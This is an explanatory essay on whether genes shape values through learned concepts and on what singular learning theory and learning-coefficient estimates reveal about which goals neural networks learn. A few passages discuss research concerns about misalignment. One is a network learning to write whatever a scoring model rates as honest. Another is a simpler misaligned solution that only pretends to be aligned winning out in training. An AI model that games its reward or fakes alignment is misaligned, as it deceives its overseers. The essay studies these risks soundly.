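Newborns prefer to look at faces. In 1991 the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that a crude mechanism below the cortex turns a newborn's attention towards face-like patterns, which gives the cortex the examples it needs to learn about faces properly. This mechanism may not require experience after birth. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) lists fetuses' recognition of face-like objects among abilities that seem to be hard-coded, along with the tendency of newly hatched turtles to head out to sea.

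Such detectors are most likely to be in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes. *A role for the superior colliculus in the modulation of threat responsiveness* (2012) reviews evidence that it helps primates to detect snakes and emotional faces. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a more direct test, in which Gongchen Yu, Leor Katz and colleagues showed monkeys pictures of faces, hands, fruit and manufactured objects. The results suggest that the superior colliculus registers a face at the edge of vision and helps to turn the eyes towards it. But the signal passes through the visual cortex before reaching the superior colliculus, as the title of The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces* indicates. This is a problem for Byrnes's argument that the steering part needs its own visual processing because genes cannot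 predict where the cortex will store a pattern. The monkeys were also adults with long experience of faces, so the experiment cannot show whether their preference for faces was inborn.

Evidence from the hypothalamus is stronger. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases that classify cells across the whole mouse brain by their active genes. The cortex and other learning regions mostly repeat the same cell types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised ones. Biologists had expected to find the greatest variety of neurons in the cortex. Chen and Macosko explain the finding with the same division that Byrnes draws. A learning system can grow by adding copies of one design, but every inborn reaction needs its own circuitry. Swallowing, for example, requires the brain to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing.

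Experiments have connected some cell types to particular feelings, although a long list of cell types doesn't show that each one produces a drive. In rodents, stimulating specific groups of cells can produce thirst, air hunger, itch, nausea or something like the experience of social isolation. In rare human cases, stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. So the steering part can produce social emotions as well as appetites. These cases don't show how the right situations normally come to trigger shame, which is the part of the problem Turner raised.

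Pope and Turner described the inborn reward circuits as crude, which now looks like the weakest part of their theory. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes that evolution built many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. Byrnes guesses that describing the inborn circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. By that estimate, genes specify a tiny fraction of what a person wants, but far more than a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain.

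### The size of the genome

A separate argument for learning is that the human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) notes that genes do specify nearly all of the wiring in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put the capacity of the human genome at about 10⁹ bits, whereas a full list of the connections in the cortex might need at least 10¹⁵. Human genes must therefore specify rules for wiring rather than individual connections.

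Zador and his co-authors tested how much ability such rules could carry. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, which it did with 98% accuracy. They then trained a much smaller network, standing in for the genome, to generate the large one. Given labels for any two neurons, it outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers wanted a small network G that kept the following quantity low:

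J = E₀(G) + γH(G).

Here E₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, H is the small network's complexity, and γ sets the balance between them. At 322-fold compression, a small network with about 2,000 parameters produced a digit recogniser that was 94% accurate before such training. At 1,038-fold compression, the accuracy was still 79%.

The size of the genome therefore does not by itself rule out innate knowledge. But the experiment mostly doesn't address Turner's problem. The digit network has a fixed output for each digit, whereas Turner asks how genes could attach a reaction to a concept that each brain stores in its own way. The researchers also trained the small network on the weights of the trained large network, and genes receive no such copy from an adult brain. Shuvaev and colleagues say they did not intend a detailed model of evolution.

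Their results on new tasks are more suggestive. Wiring rules from the digit task slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothing. In a deeper network trained on photographs, rules for the first two layers gave a head start in learning to read house numbers, but rules for the last two layers made learning worse than starting from random weights. Early layers tend to detect simple features such as edges, and later layers combine them into the categories of a particular task. If brains are similar, inherited wiring would be more useful for simple features than for concepts.

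### Heritable values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in October 2022 that the genetics of behaviour contradicts shard theory. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within some population, that genetic differences account for:

h² = variance due to genes / total variance.

Miller cited a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49. Growing up in the same family typically made little difference. Political values are about 40% heritable, and researchers have found genetic influence on religious belief, moral intuitions and vegetarianism. Miller thought shard theory implied the opposite, that genes set up a few rewards that everyone shares and differences in values come from upbringing.

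Before Miller's essay appeared, Turner had answered a similar objection from another reader by arguing that a trait can be heritable without being hard-coded. Mathematical ability is heritable, yet our ancestors did no algebra, so natural selection is very unlikely to have built circuits for it. Genes might instead affect how fast certain brain regions learn, or how their neurons first connect. Pope said that shard theory predicts no particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. His own guess was that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait.

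Turner is right that heritability does not show that genes encode values directly. Genes influence whether people vote, but no gene contains a concept of a ballot. A person might vote because they are sociable or conscientious, and genes could affect either trait through general features of the brain. This explanation fits Miller's own summary of the genetics, in which most traits depend on many genes with small effects and each gene affects many traits. The low estimates for the influence of family environment also need careful interpretation, because these studies usually compare people within one culture and can miss what that culture teaches everyone.

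Miller also pointed out that heritability often rises with age, though one might expect a lifetime of learning to reduce it. The heritability of intelligence, for instance, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Byrnes found this unsurprising because people with similar inborn rewards gradually settle into similar lives, so learning can increase the effect of genes. A child whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing may never meet such ideas at home, but will probably come across them as an adult.

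Miller also objected that Turner had misunderstood evolution. Genes don't need to scan a finished organ to build it, or no animal could have evolved a spine or a retina. Natural selection keeps the variants that work. But a retina has much the same structure in everyone, so selection can act on the genes that build it. If the neurons that represent death differ between people, a gene that connected fear to a particular set of them would help one person but not that person's children.

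Miller's evidence is therefore compatible with the inaccessibility claim, but it counts against the idea that everyone has the same few simple rewards. If people differ genetically in what they find rewarding, some of the differences in their values come from their reward circuits rather than their experiences. This gives shard theorists a reason to study reward circuits much more closely.

### What follows for neural networks

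The evidence favours a version of the weak reading in which genes influence learned concepts only indirectly, but through many specialised signals. Most people come to care about their families even though no gene encodes the concept of a family. Pope finds this encouraging and expects that developers will be able to guide an AI's values by similar indirect methods, without first having to find the right concepts inside it.

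Pope also thinks it helps that people vary so much in how altruistic they are. Choosing the most altruistic person from a random sample of 1,024 takes only 10 bits of selection, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and that person would be much more caring than average. No amount of selection among people would produce one who could fly. So small changes to the human learning process might greatly improve its results. A reader objected that this works only because people are already fairly caring. A random sample of all possible agents would also vary, but perhaps none of them would care about anyone. Networks do not start with human reward circuits, so they may be closer to that random sample than to people.

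The specialised signals make the method harder to copy than Pope suggests. If human kindness depends on dozens of inborn circuits, a developer who copied only the general recipe of prediction and reward would leave most of them out. Byrnes expects AI systems to lack human social instincts unless researchers work out how those instincts operate and persuade developers to include them.

Suppose instead that the claim is false, and genes do connect values directly to learned concepts. This would weaken the case for shard theory, because some human values would come from built-in connections that no network has. If developers could copy the mechanism, they could connect a network's values to a concept such as human welfare, which would be more useful to them than shard theory. Otherwise, human values would be a poor guide to what training can achieve.

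In either case, developers have options that the genome lacks. Genes have to set up every circuit before the brain has learned anything, but developers can stop training halfway, examine what the network has learned and then decide what to reward. Researchers have even changed where a maze-solving network goes by editing its internal activity. Developers also choose the training data, whereas genes don't control which rooms a child grows up in. If engineers worry that the tidying robot will come to value red things, they can paint half the litter blue.

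Developers can also base rewards on learned concepts. For example, a second language model can score a conversation for honesty, and training can use that score as the reward. Human genes have nothing comparable, since they would need a circuit that could recognize honesty at birth. So even if genes can only reward sweetness, warmth or the sight of a face, developers don't necessarily face the same limit.

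Developers do share one difficulty with the genome. The second model scores what the network writes, so a network might earn high scores because it is honest or because it has learned to write what the second model scores as honest. The critic who proposed identifying concepts by examples had a related worry that the method might work in people and in current networks, but that a much more capable system could have such different concepts that no single one matched the examples as developers intended.

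## What singular learning theory proves

When different groups of parameter settings fit the training data about equally well, singular learning theory can be used to calculate which group an idealised Bayesian learner will favour, and how that changes as the data grow. This is narrower than calculating which of several possible values a training run will produce, which the argument from human learning gives no way to do. Most of the reasoning needs only powers and logarithms.

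### Why networks are singular

The freedom to rescale the weights going into and out of a neuron is enough to make a network singular, but Murfet told Filan that this is the boring case. Almost every solution has this freedom, so it gives none of them an advantage. Only some solutions have other freedoms. Hoogland gives the example of a dead neuron, whose output is zero for every input. The weights out of it can take any values without affecting the result, so a solution with dead neurons has more freedom than one that uses every neuron. Murfet calls this kind of freedom degeneracy.

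A network with only two weights, a and b, can have a singularity, which is a point where the set of best parameters stops being a smooth curve or surface. Suppose the network's output for an input x is abx, and the correct output is always zero. Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is then perfect, and these settings form a cross on a graph with a and b as axes. The singularity is the centre of the cross, where the two lines meet. From there the weights can move along either line without changing the output, while from any other point on the cross they can move along only one.

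Classical statistics assumes that the loss near its minimum is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. With enough data, the posterior then forms a bell curve around that point. Watanabe (2022) explains in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that no bell curve fits the posterior of a singular model.

### Measuring a solution by its volume

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) measure the complexity of a solution w* using the volume V(ε) of nearby parameters whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the loss at w*. The learning coefficient describes how fast this volume shrinks as ε shrinks.

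If a model has one parameter w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). When ε is 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the interval for the flatter loss, w⁴, is ten times as long. When ε is 0.00000001, it is a hundred times as long. The exponent on ε is the learning coefficient, λ, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution.

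In a regular model with d parameters, the loss near the minimum behaves like a sum of d squares. The parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum therefore fill a d-dimensional ball of radius about √ε. The ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d, which is ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2. Murfet's example of a singular model has ten parameters, but the loss near the solution is a sum of only eight squares. The other two parameters are free, so λ is 4 instead of 5. Twice λ is a rough count of the parameters a solution uses, although it need not be a whole number.

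The general formula is

V(ε) ≈ cε^λ(−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. When m is 1, λ also has a meaning in terms of information. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to pick out the parameters that still qualify. For a regular model with ten parameters, that is five bits.

Lau and colleagues prove that the coefficient λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, so rewriting the same network in different units does not make it simpler. Some older measures of how flat a minimum is do change. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that a region's coefficient is the lowest found at any of its best points, so widening the region can lower the coefficient but never raise it. A single very degenerate point can therefore determine the coefficient of the whole region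 around it. The coefficient also depends on the data, so the same weights can be a simple solution for one dataset and a complex one for another.

### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ(w), which gives a probability to each parameter setting before any data arrive. It then multiplies the prior by the probability that each setting gives to the data. If Lₙ(w) is the average loss over n training examples, and the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the data have probability exp(−nLₙ(w)). Adding up over a region U of parameter space gives

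Zₙ(U) = ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, over all w in U.

The posterior probability of a region U is Zₙ(U) divided by the same integral over the whole space, so the region with the largest Z is the most probable. The free energy of a region is F = −log Z, which is lowest for the most probable region.

A rough argument shows how F depends on λ. A parameter whose loss is 1/n above the region's minimum has its weight cut by a factor of e, about 2.7. At 10/n above the minimum, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. Nearly all the weight therefore comes from parameters within a few times 1/n of the best loss. Their volume is roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). So Z is roughly exp(−nL) × n^(−λ), and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

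F = nL + λ log n + smaller terms.

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average training loss at the best solution in the region, λ is that solution's learning coefficient, and log is the natural logarithm. The smaller terms are −(m−1) log log n and a random quantity that doesn't grow with n. As long as the prior gives the solution some probability, it affects only the random quantity, so with plenty of data it matters less than the loss and the learning coefficient.

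In a regular model with d parameters, the formula becomes nL + (d/2) log n. This is the older Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to penalise models for having many parameters. The penalty is smaller for a singular solution with the same number of parameters.

The rough argument ignores that volumes near a singularity are hard to calculate and that the training loss varies with the particular examples drawn. Watanabe dealt with both difficulties by using the resolution of singularities, a theorem that guarantees new coordinates u in which the loss minus its minimum is a product of even powers, such as u₁^(2k₁) × u₂^(2k₂). The change of coordinates also multiplies each small piece of volume by another product of powers, u₁^(h₁) × u₂^(h₂). The coefficient is then the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) across the coordinates.

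In polar coordinates, for example, the loss w₁² + w₂² becomes r², so k is 1. A small piece of area becomes r dr dθ, so h is 1. The formula gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches d/2 for two parameters. Furman and Lau's *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains how the integral and the shrinking volume lead to the same number.

### A switch between two solutions

Suppose that solution A has a learning coefficient of 2 and solution B has a coefficient of 10, but A's loss is higher by 0.01 per example. Leaving out the smaller terms, the difference between their free energies is

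F(A) − F(B) = 0.01n − 8 log n.

The posterior favours A while this is negative. The two solutions are level when n/log n = 800, which happens near n = 7,100.

| Training examples | A's penalty for inaccuracy (0.01n) | B's penalty for complexity (8 log n) | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 55 | A |
| 5,000 | 50 | 68 | A |
| 7,100 | 71 | 71 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 100 | 74 | B |

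The change is abrupt because these are differences between logarithms. The posterior odds are about 80 to 1 for A at 6,600 examples and about 90 to 1 for B at 7,600. The smaller terms can change when the switch happens. If they favoured B by five units, it would happen 500 to 600 examples earlier.

For the tidying robot, A might be "go after red things" and B "go after litter". The formula is about prediction, so suppose the robot learns by predicting what a human demonstrator will do. If one demonstration in a hundred involves blue litter, and A's loss is one unit higher than B's on each of those, the average gap is 0.01. With the invented coefficients above, the posterior then favours A until the robot has seen about 7,100 demonstrations. If the engineers doubled the share of demonstrations with blue litter, the posterior would switch to B at about 3,200, assuming the same coefficients.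 The coefficients might change, though, because they depend on the data.

If all the litter were red, the gap would be zero and the switch would never happen. The odds in favour of red-seeking would grow in proportion to n⁸, so more demonstrations of the same kind would put more of the posterior probability on the wrong goal.

### What the theorems cover

Watanabe's results hold under several conditions:

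- The training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The parameters lie in a bounded region that includes its edges.
- The loss is analytic, meaning that near every point a power series describes it exactly. Networks built from the common ReLU unit, which has a kink at zero, do not meet this condition.
- The model has "relatively finite variance". All the best parameters must make the same predictions on the training distribution, and the variation in their advantage from one example to the next must shrink as other parameters approach them in loss.

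The variance condition holds automatically if some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly. Watanabe notes that if no setting of a singular model does, the condition generally fails, and the free energy then behaves differently. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. No language model reproduces the distribution of human text exactly, so for these models the condition is an extra assumption.

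Given the conditions, Watanabe proves where the posterior concentrates when n is large. He also proves that the learner's average loss on new examples exceeds the best possible loss by about λ/n. In a regular model with a million parameters, λ would be 500,000, and the learner would need 50 million examples to reduce this excess to 0.01. With a λ of 10, it would need only a thousand. A very large network can therefore predict well from limited data if its solution is degenerate enough.

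The new examples have to come from the same distribution as the training data, though. If the robot trained in rooms with only red litter, neither theorem covers a room with blue litter. The theorems also don't cover values, because they describe a solution only by its loss and coefficient.

### From solutions to values

Networks with the same training loss can work in different ways, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call underspecification. Hoogland divides this into two problems. Two networks can reach the same loss but behave differently on the training data, for example by making different mistakes. They can also behave identically throughout training and differ afterwards, as when one is aligned and the other only pretends to be. A researcher who knows the loss and coefficient of a region therefore still has to look inside its networks, or test them in other situations, to find out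 what they do.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue that a simpler but misaligned solution can win. If the misaligned solution has a coefficient lower by Δλ and a loss higher by ΔL, the posterior favours it as long as

n/log n < Δλ/ΔL.

This can happen even when the aligned behaviour alone has the lowest possible loss on the training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect the misaligned solution to be simpler in many cases because human values involve many exceptions, edge cases and fine distinctions. A shortcut that follows the rules on most training inputs may need fewer effective parameters. They add that developers often compress models to run on phones or robots, which trades accuracy for simplicity and could make the problem worse.

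Watanabe's formula implies the inequality, but it does not show that misaligned solutions are simpler. That claim comes from a general argument about human values, and no measured coefficients support it. Simplicity can also favour the solution that engineers want. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Carroll and others of small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. Of the two solutions they could learn, one worked on new problems and the other memorised the training problems. The general solution had the lower estimated coefficient, so the preference for simplicity favoured it, and training approached it first. Further training then moved the networks towards memorisation.

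Applying any of this to an agent trained by reward requires extending the theory further. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable expected reward and the expected reward of a given policy.

### Gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior

The most obvious criticism is that SGD differs from the Bayesian updating the theory describes. Watanabe's result on new examples is about predictions averaged over the whole posterior, but SGD produces one network. The formula also describes what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas engineers watch a network change over training steps. Researchers who apply the theory to training usually assume that more steps act like more examples. Elliott and colleagues still call the link between the posterior's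 jumps and the stages of SGD training a conjecture.

Once there is enough data, a posterior can shift its probability from red-seekers to litter-seekers, however far apart they are in parameter space. SGD has to move a network there in small steps, and the network may stay where it is if the steps in between raise the loss. Lau and colleagues also found that changing the step size affects the estimated complexity of the solution SGD reaches, but Watanabe's formula contains no step size.

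Hoogland's answer is to derive predictions from the Bayesian account and test them on real networks. The regression study is one success. Murfet points to another in deep linear networks, which only multiply several matrices together. When they start from small weights, these networks tend to learn a crude approximation of the target first and then refine it in stages, in the order of complexity that the Bayesian theory predicts. But Murfet says they are less degenerate than ordinary networks in important ways, so the success may not carry over to ordinary networks.

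Joar Skalse, a prominent critic of the theory, does not press this objection. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), he considers gradient descent similar enough to Bayesian sampling in practice. One commenter disagrees, arguing that networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic in which numbers wrap round, as on a clock) sometimes memorise the answers when a general method is available. The commenter thinks nobody can explain this without distinguishing gradient descent from sampling.

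### Whether real datasets are large enough

The theorems describe what happens as the number of training examples, n, goes to infinity while the network stays the same size. Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts the theorems but argues that they may not apply at realistic sizes. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee that the formula holds grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

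Vaintrob also objects that exact degeneracy is fragile. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.000001w². Then λ is 1/2, because the w² term is larger when w is below 0.001. But with n examples, differences in loss smaller than about 1/n have little effect on learning. Until n approaches a trillion, the w⁴ term matters more, and the volume shrinks as though λ were 1/4. So 1/4 is the more useful number at any realistic n, but the theorem gives 1/2. Any real network is likely to have small extra terms like this one, except where an exact symmetry such as rescaling rules them out.

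Vaintrob describes two cases where the theory's predictions fail, but doesn't show the full working. The first is modular addition, where a different theory predicts the free energy well. That theory treats each neuron's weights as random draws from a shared distribution. The leading term of its prediction is irrational, whereas Watanabe's λ is always rational. The second case is approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two thinner ones. Singular learning theory makes a clear prediction if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In real networks the singular values decrease gradually, and Vaintrob finds that the theory then gets even the rate of growth wrong.

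Vaintrob acknowledges that worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic. The commenter who raised modular addition as an objection to Skalse thought realistic samples were large enough to reveal approximate singularities. Vaintrob also values the experiments that use the theory's measurements. Free energy and related quantities make sense at any sample size, so an estimate can be informative about a network even where Watanabe's theorem does not explain it.

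### Simple parameters and simple functions

Skalse's main objection is that a function with a low learning coefficient need not be simple. This objection would stand even if SGD were exactly Bayesian and data were unlimited. Although many functions fit the training data, large networks usually find ones that also work on new examples, and Skalse thinks the explanation must be a bias towards simple functions. The posterior's preference for low learning coefficients may not be such a bias, because a low coefficient means that many nearby parameters compute almost the same function, which could be very complicated.

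Skalse illustrated this with a polynomial built from 15 parameters. Murfet was unsure whether that example had the coefficients Skalse claimed, but agreed that such models exist, and Lau and colleagues later constructed a clearer one. It has a single parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x).

Here f₁ is a very simple function, such as one that returns its input unchanged, and f₂ is a table of random answers. Near w = 1, the squared error relative to f₁ grows like (1 − w)², so its coefficient is 1/2. Near w = 0, the squared error relative to f₂ grows like w¹⁶, so its coefficient is 1/16. The lower coefficient makes the random table the simpler solution by the theory's measure. If the two functions differ by about one unit, every w below 0.56 reproduces the random table to within a loss of 0.0001, while only values above about 0.9987 reproduce the simple function as closely.

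Murfet responded that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular predict well on natural data, though Murfet thinks it comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can predict well at all. Murfet also conceded that some introductions to the theory had given readers the wrong impression. Skalse agreed that this gap was exactly the criticism. They also agree on much of the rest, since Skalse expects low coefficients to go with simple functions in real networks. Lau and colleagues suspect the same, because a network's weights seem more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made answers. This is plausible, but nobody has derived it from the theory.

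Skalse prefers to study directly which functions a network's parameters produce. On this account, simple functions take up exponentially more of parameter space than complicated ones, and SGD picks more or less at random among the parameters that fit the data. Skalse argues that this explains generalisation without singular learning theory. Foré replies in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* that such work also studies singular models and could count as part of the theory. Both approaches measure volumes of parameters. Skalse's measures how much of the space produces a given function, while the learning coefficient measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the allowed error decreases.

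The objection applies to values as much as to prediction. "Go after red things" sounds simpler than "go after litter", but the theory does not imply that its coefficient is lower. Going after red things might well be simpler for a robot with colour cameras and no experience of litter. If the robot had already learned to recognise litter from millions of photographs, going after litter might be just as simple, or simpler. Engineers would have to estimate the coefficients in the trained network to find out which goal is simpler.

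## What complexity estimates reveal about a network's goals

Mathematicians have worked out exact learning coefficients for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists mixture models, three-layer perceptrons, deep linear networks and factor analysis among them. For the tidying robot, or any language model, engineers would have to estimate the coefficient at the trained weights. The standard method, from Lau and colleagues, gives a single number, the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC).

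### How the estimator works

The method shakes the network's weights and measures how much the loss rises. If a solution uses few effective parameters, most small changes do little harm. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start at the trained weights w* and record their average loss, L(w*).
2. Add a pull towards w*, so that the samples stay nearby.
3. Move the weights by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each step.
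4. Discard the early steps, during which the loss is still climbing, and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract L(w*) from this average and multiply by nβ.

Each SGLD step is

w → w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε ξ,

and the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average sampled loss − L(w*)).

Here n is the number of examples, ε is the step size, γ is the strength of the pull and ξ is noise drawn from a bell curve. The inverse temperature β, usually 1/log n, sets how strongly the loss influences the weights relative to the noise.

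Multiplying by nβ turns the rise in loss into a weighted count of directions. If we ignore the pull and suppose that the loss rises as the square of the distance moved in some direction, the noise spreads the weights until the average excess loss in that direction is 1/(2nβ). A steeper slope keeps the weights closer to w* but doesn't change this average. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance gives 1/4, and a flat direction gives zero. These values match those from the definition by shrinking volumes. In Murfet's example of ten parameters, two of them free, the estimate would be 4.

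### How the settings affect the result

Lau and colleagues give practical advice on most of the settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the tradeoff in choosing nβ.

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Loss weight, nβ | Samples can cross into the region of a different solution | Samples barely move, so the estimate is noisier |
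| Pull, γ | Samples wander off, sometimes to weights with lower loss | The pull outweighs the loss, and the shape of the landscape stops mattering |
| Step size, ε | The sampler does not settle in time, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors push the estimate up or make the run fail |
| Number of steps | The estimate is too low | The run wastes computing time |

Choosing γ, the strength of the pull, is partly a matter of judgement. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets it so that the samples cover the whole local minimum without reaching neighbouring ones, which assumes that one can tell where a minimum ends.

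A formula that Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, use for quadratic losses shows how much this choice can matter. If μ is the curvature of the loss in some direction, that direction adds

½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. With 5,475 examples, nβ is 636. A direction with a curvature of 0.01 then adds 0.43 when γ is 1, but only 0.03 when γ is 100. The same direction of the same network counts almost fully under one setting and hardly at all under the other.

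Ji and colleagues measured the curvatures in a language model with a billion parameters and found no gap between steep and flat directions, which makes the choice of settings matter more. Over part of the range they tested, making the loss a hundred times stronger relative to the pull increased the quadratic part of the estimate about fifteenfold. Vaintrob's objection that exact degeneracy is fragile therefore applies to measurements too. For a network like this, an LLC estimate describes the landscape at one chosen scale, and two estimates are comparable only if they were made with the same settings.

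### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks provide the best test, because the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficients in 2024. Lau and colleagues randomly generated many such networks, with up to 100 million parameters, and found that the estimates closely matched the formula. The estimates remained accurate when the researchers first trained with SGD to find a solution, as they would in practice. The sampler needed a long time to settle, so the researchers used only the last 10% of each run. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* also tests small ReLU networks, where sampling with small batches gave nearly the same results as sampling with the full dataset.

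The comparison with Aoyagi's formula was only approximate, because the formula gives the lowest coefficient of any perfect solution, while Lau and colleagues took their estimates at randomly chosen perfect solutions, whose coefficients could be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, therefore tested five samplers on solutions they had built so that the exact coefficients could be calculated. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. At the step sizes where its average error was near zero, a significant fraction of its runs broke down. RMSProp-SGLD, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, did better over a wider range of step sizes, though it overestimated the coefficients at typical solutions. It also ranked networks by complexity more accurately, which matters more than the absolute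 value in most applications.

No theorem explains why these samplers work. Existing proofs that SGLD converges rely on assumptions about how fast the gradient grows, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks violate these assumptions. In a small language model, plain SGLD could also return plausible but wrong values with no warning sign, so a researcher with no true value to compare against may not notice the error.

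In a small independent test, Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained networks that compress 100 inputs through a layer of r units and expand them again. Theory gives a coefficient of 100r − 0.5r², and the curve that best fit the estimates had terms of 87.3r and −0.43r². The curve has the predicted shape, but both terms are 13 to 14% too small.

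Lakkapragada also fitted polynomials. The theory predicts that a polynomial's complexity is half the number of its coefficients, but the estimates were lower. The formula with γ suggests why. When x is at most 0.5, x²⁰ is at most about 0.000001, so its coefficient has almost no effect on the loss. The pull outweighs that effect, and the estimator treats the coefficient as free. Lakkapragada's own explanation is that different coefficients can give the same function when the inputs lie in a short interval, but this can't be right, because a polynomial's values on any interval determine its coefficients.

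### Weights that are not at a minimum

The estimator assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss. If it isn't, the sampler can find weights with a lower loss than the starting point, and the estimate comes out negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps or shorter runs, though the sampler can then explore too little of the region. A stronger pull toward w* can also help, but it may overwhelm the effect of the loss. The assumption doesn't fully hold in studies that track the LLC through training, since the loss is still falling at most checkpoints.

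The problem is worse when researchers use a different loss from the one the network trained on. Ji and colleagues scored Pythia-1B, an openly released language model, on closing nested brackets correctly. The model had learned to continue ordinary text and often opened a new bracket where the task scored only closing ones, so it was far from a minimum of the bracket loss. With the usual settings, the estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 tests, with a median of −172 at one temperature. The sampler was training the model on brackets instead of exploring the area around a solution.

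The first experiments used a much weaker pull, and the samples moved so far that the model stopped working. Its loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6. A pull strong enough to prevent this, with γ around 700,000, left the loss with almost no influence on where the samples went. No tested setting of γ kept the samples close and still let the loss influence where they went.

Ji and colleagues solved the first problem by measuring how far the altered model's predictions differ from those of the original. The original is then at a minimum by definition, since no other model can match its predictions more closely. They solved the second by accepting only samples that left the predictions nearly unchanged. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also compares predictions instead of losses, partly to avoid what it calls an ad hoc localising term.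 With these changes, the estimate measures how tightly the weights must stay in place for the model to keep behaving as it does, whether or not it does the task well, and no longer measures the complexity of a good solution to the task.

### Stages of training

Zhongtian Chen, Lau and colleagues tested the theory in 2023 on a toy autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This one compresses several features into two numbers, so each feature's weights form an arrow in a plane. In the good solutions, the tips of the arrows form regular polygons. The researchers could work out the coefficients of some polygons and estimate the rest. During training, the network stayed near one polygon for a while and then jumped to another. At the jumps, the loss fell and the LLC rose, as Lau and colleagues describe. This is the clearest success of the estimates, because the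 polygons independently show which solution the network has reached.

Lakkapragada used the same toy network to test a stronger idea, that the drop in free energy predicts how long a jump takes. Across 60 training runs, the direction of the relationship depended on how he identified the jumps, and he called the result inconclusive. He also trained 500 networks on modular addition. Of these, 168 first memorised their training examples and later switched to a general method, a change called grokking. As he had predicted, networks with larger drops in free energy tended to take less time to switch, but the fit was weak. So the estimates can show that a jump has happened, but there is little evidence yet that they can predict when one will happen.

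Hoogland and colleagues moved to small transformers, including a two-layer language model with about three million parameters and a network that solved regression problems from examples in its prompt. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off, and separately checked what each network could do. The language model first learned which token tends to follow which, then learned common longer phrases, and later formed induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. These changes roughly matched the stages, although the loss curve was mostly smooth. In some stages, the LLC estimate fell while the network continued to improve, so learning doesn't always make a network more complex.

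The match between stages and abilities is suggestive. But a language model changes in many ways at once, and a researcher who measures enough abilities will probably find one that changes near any stage boundary. The evidence would be stronger if someone used the LLC to mark the stages in a new training run and specified in advance which behaviours would change.

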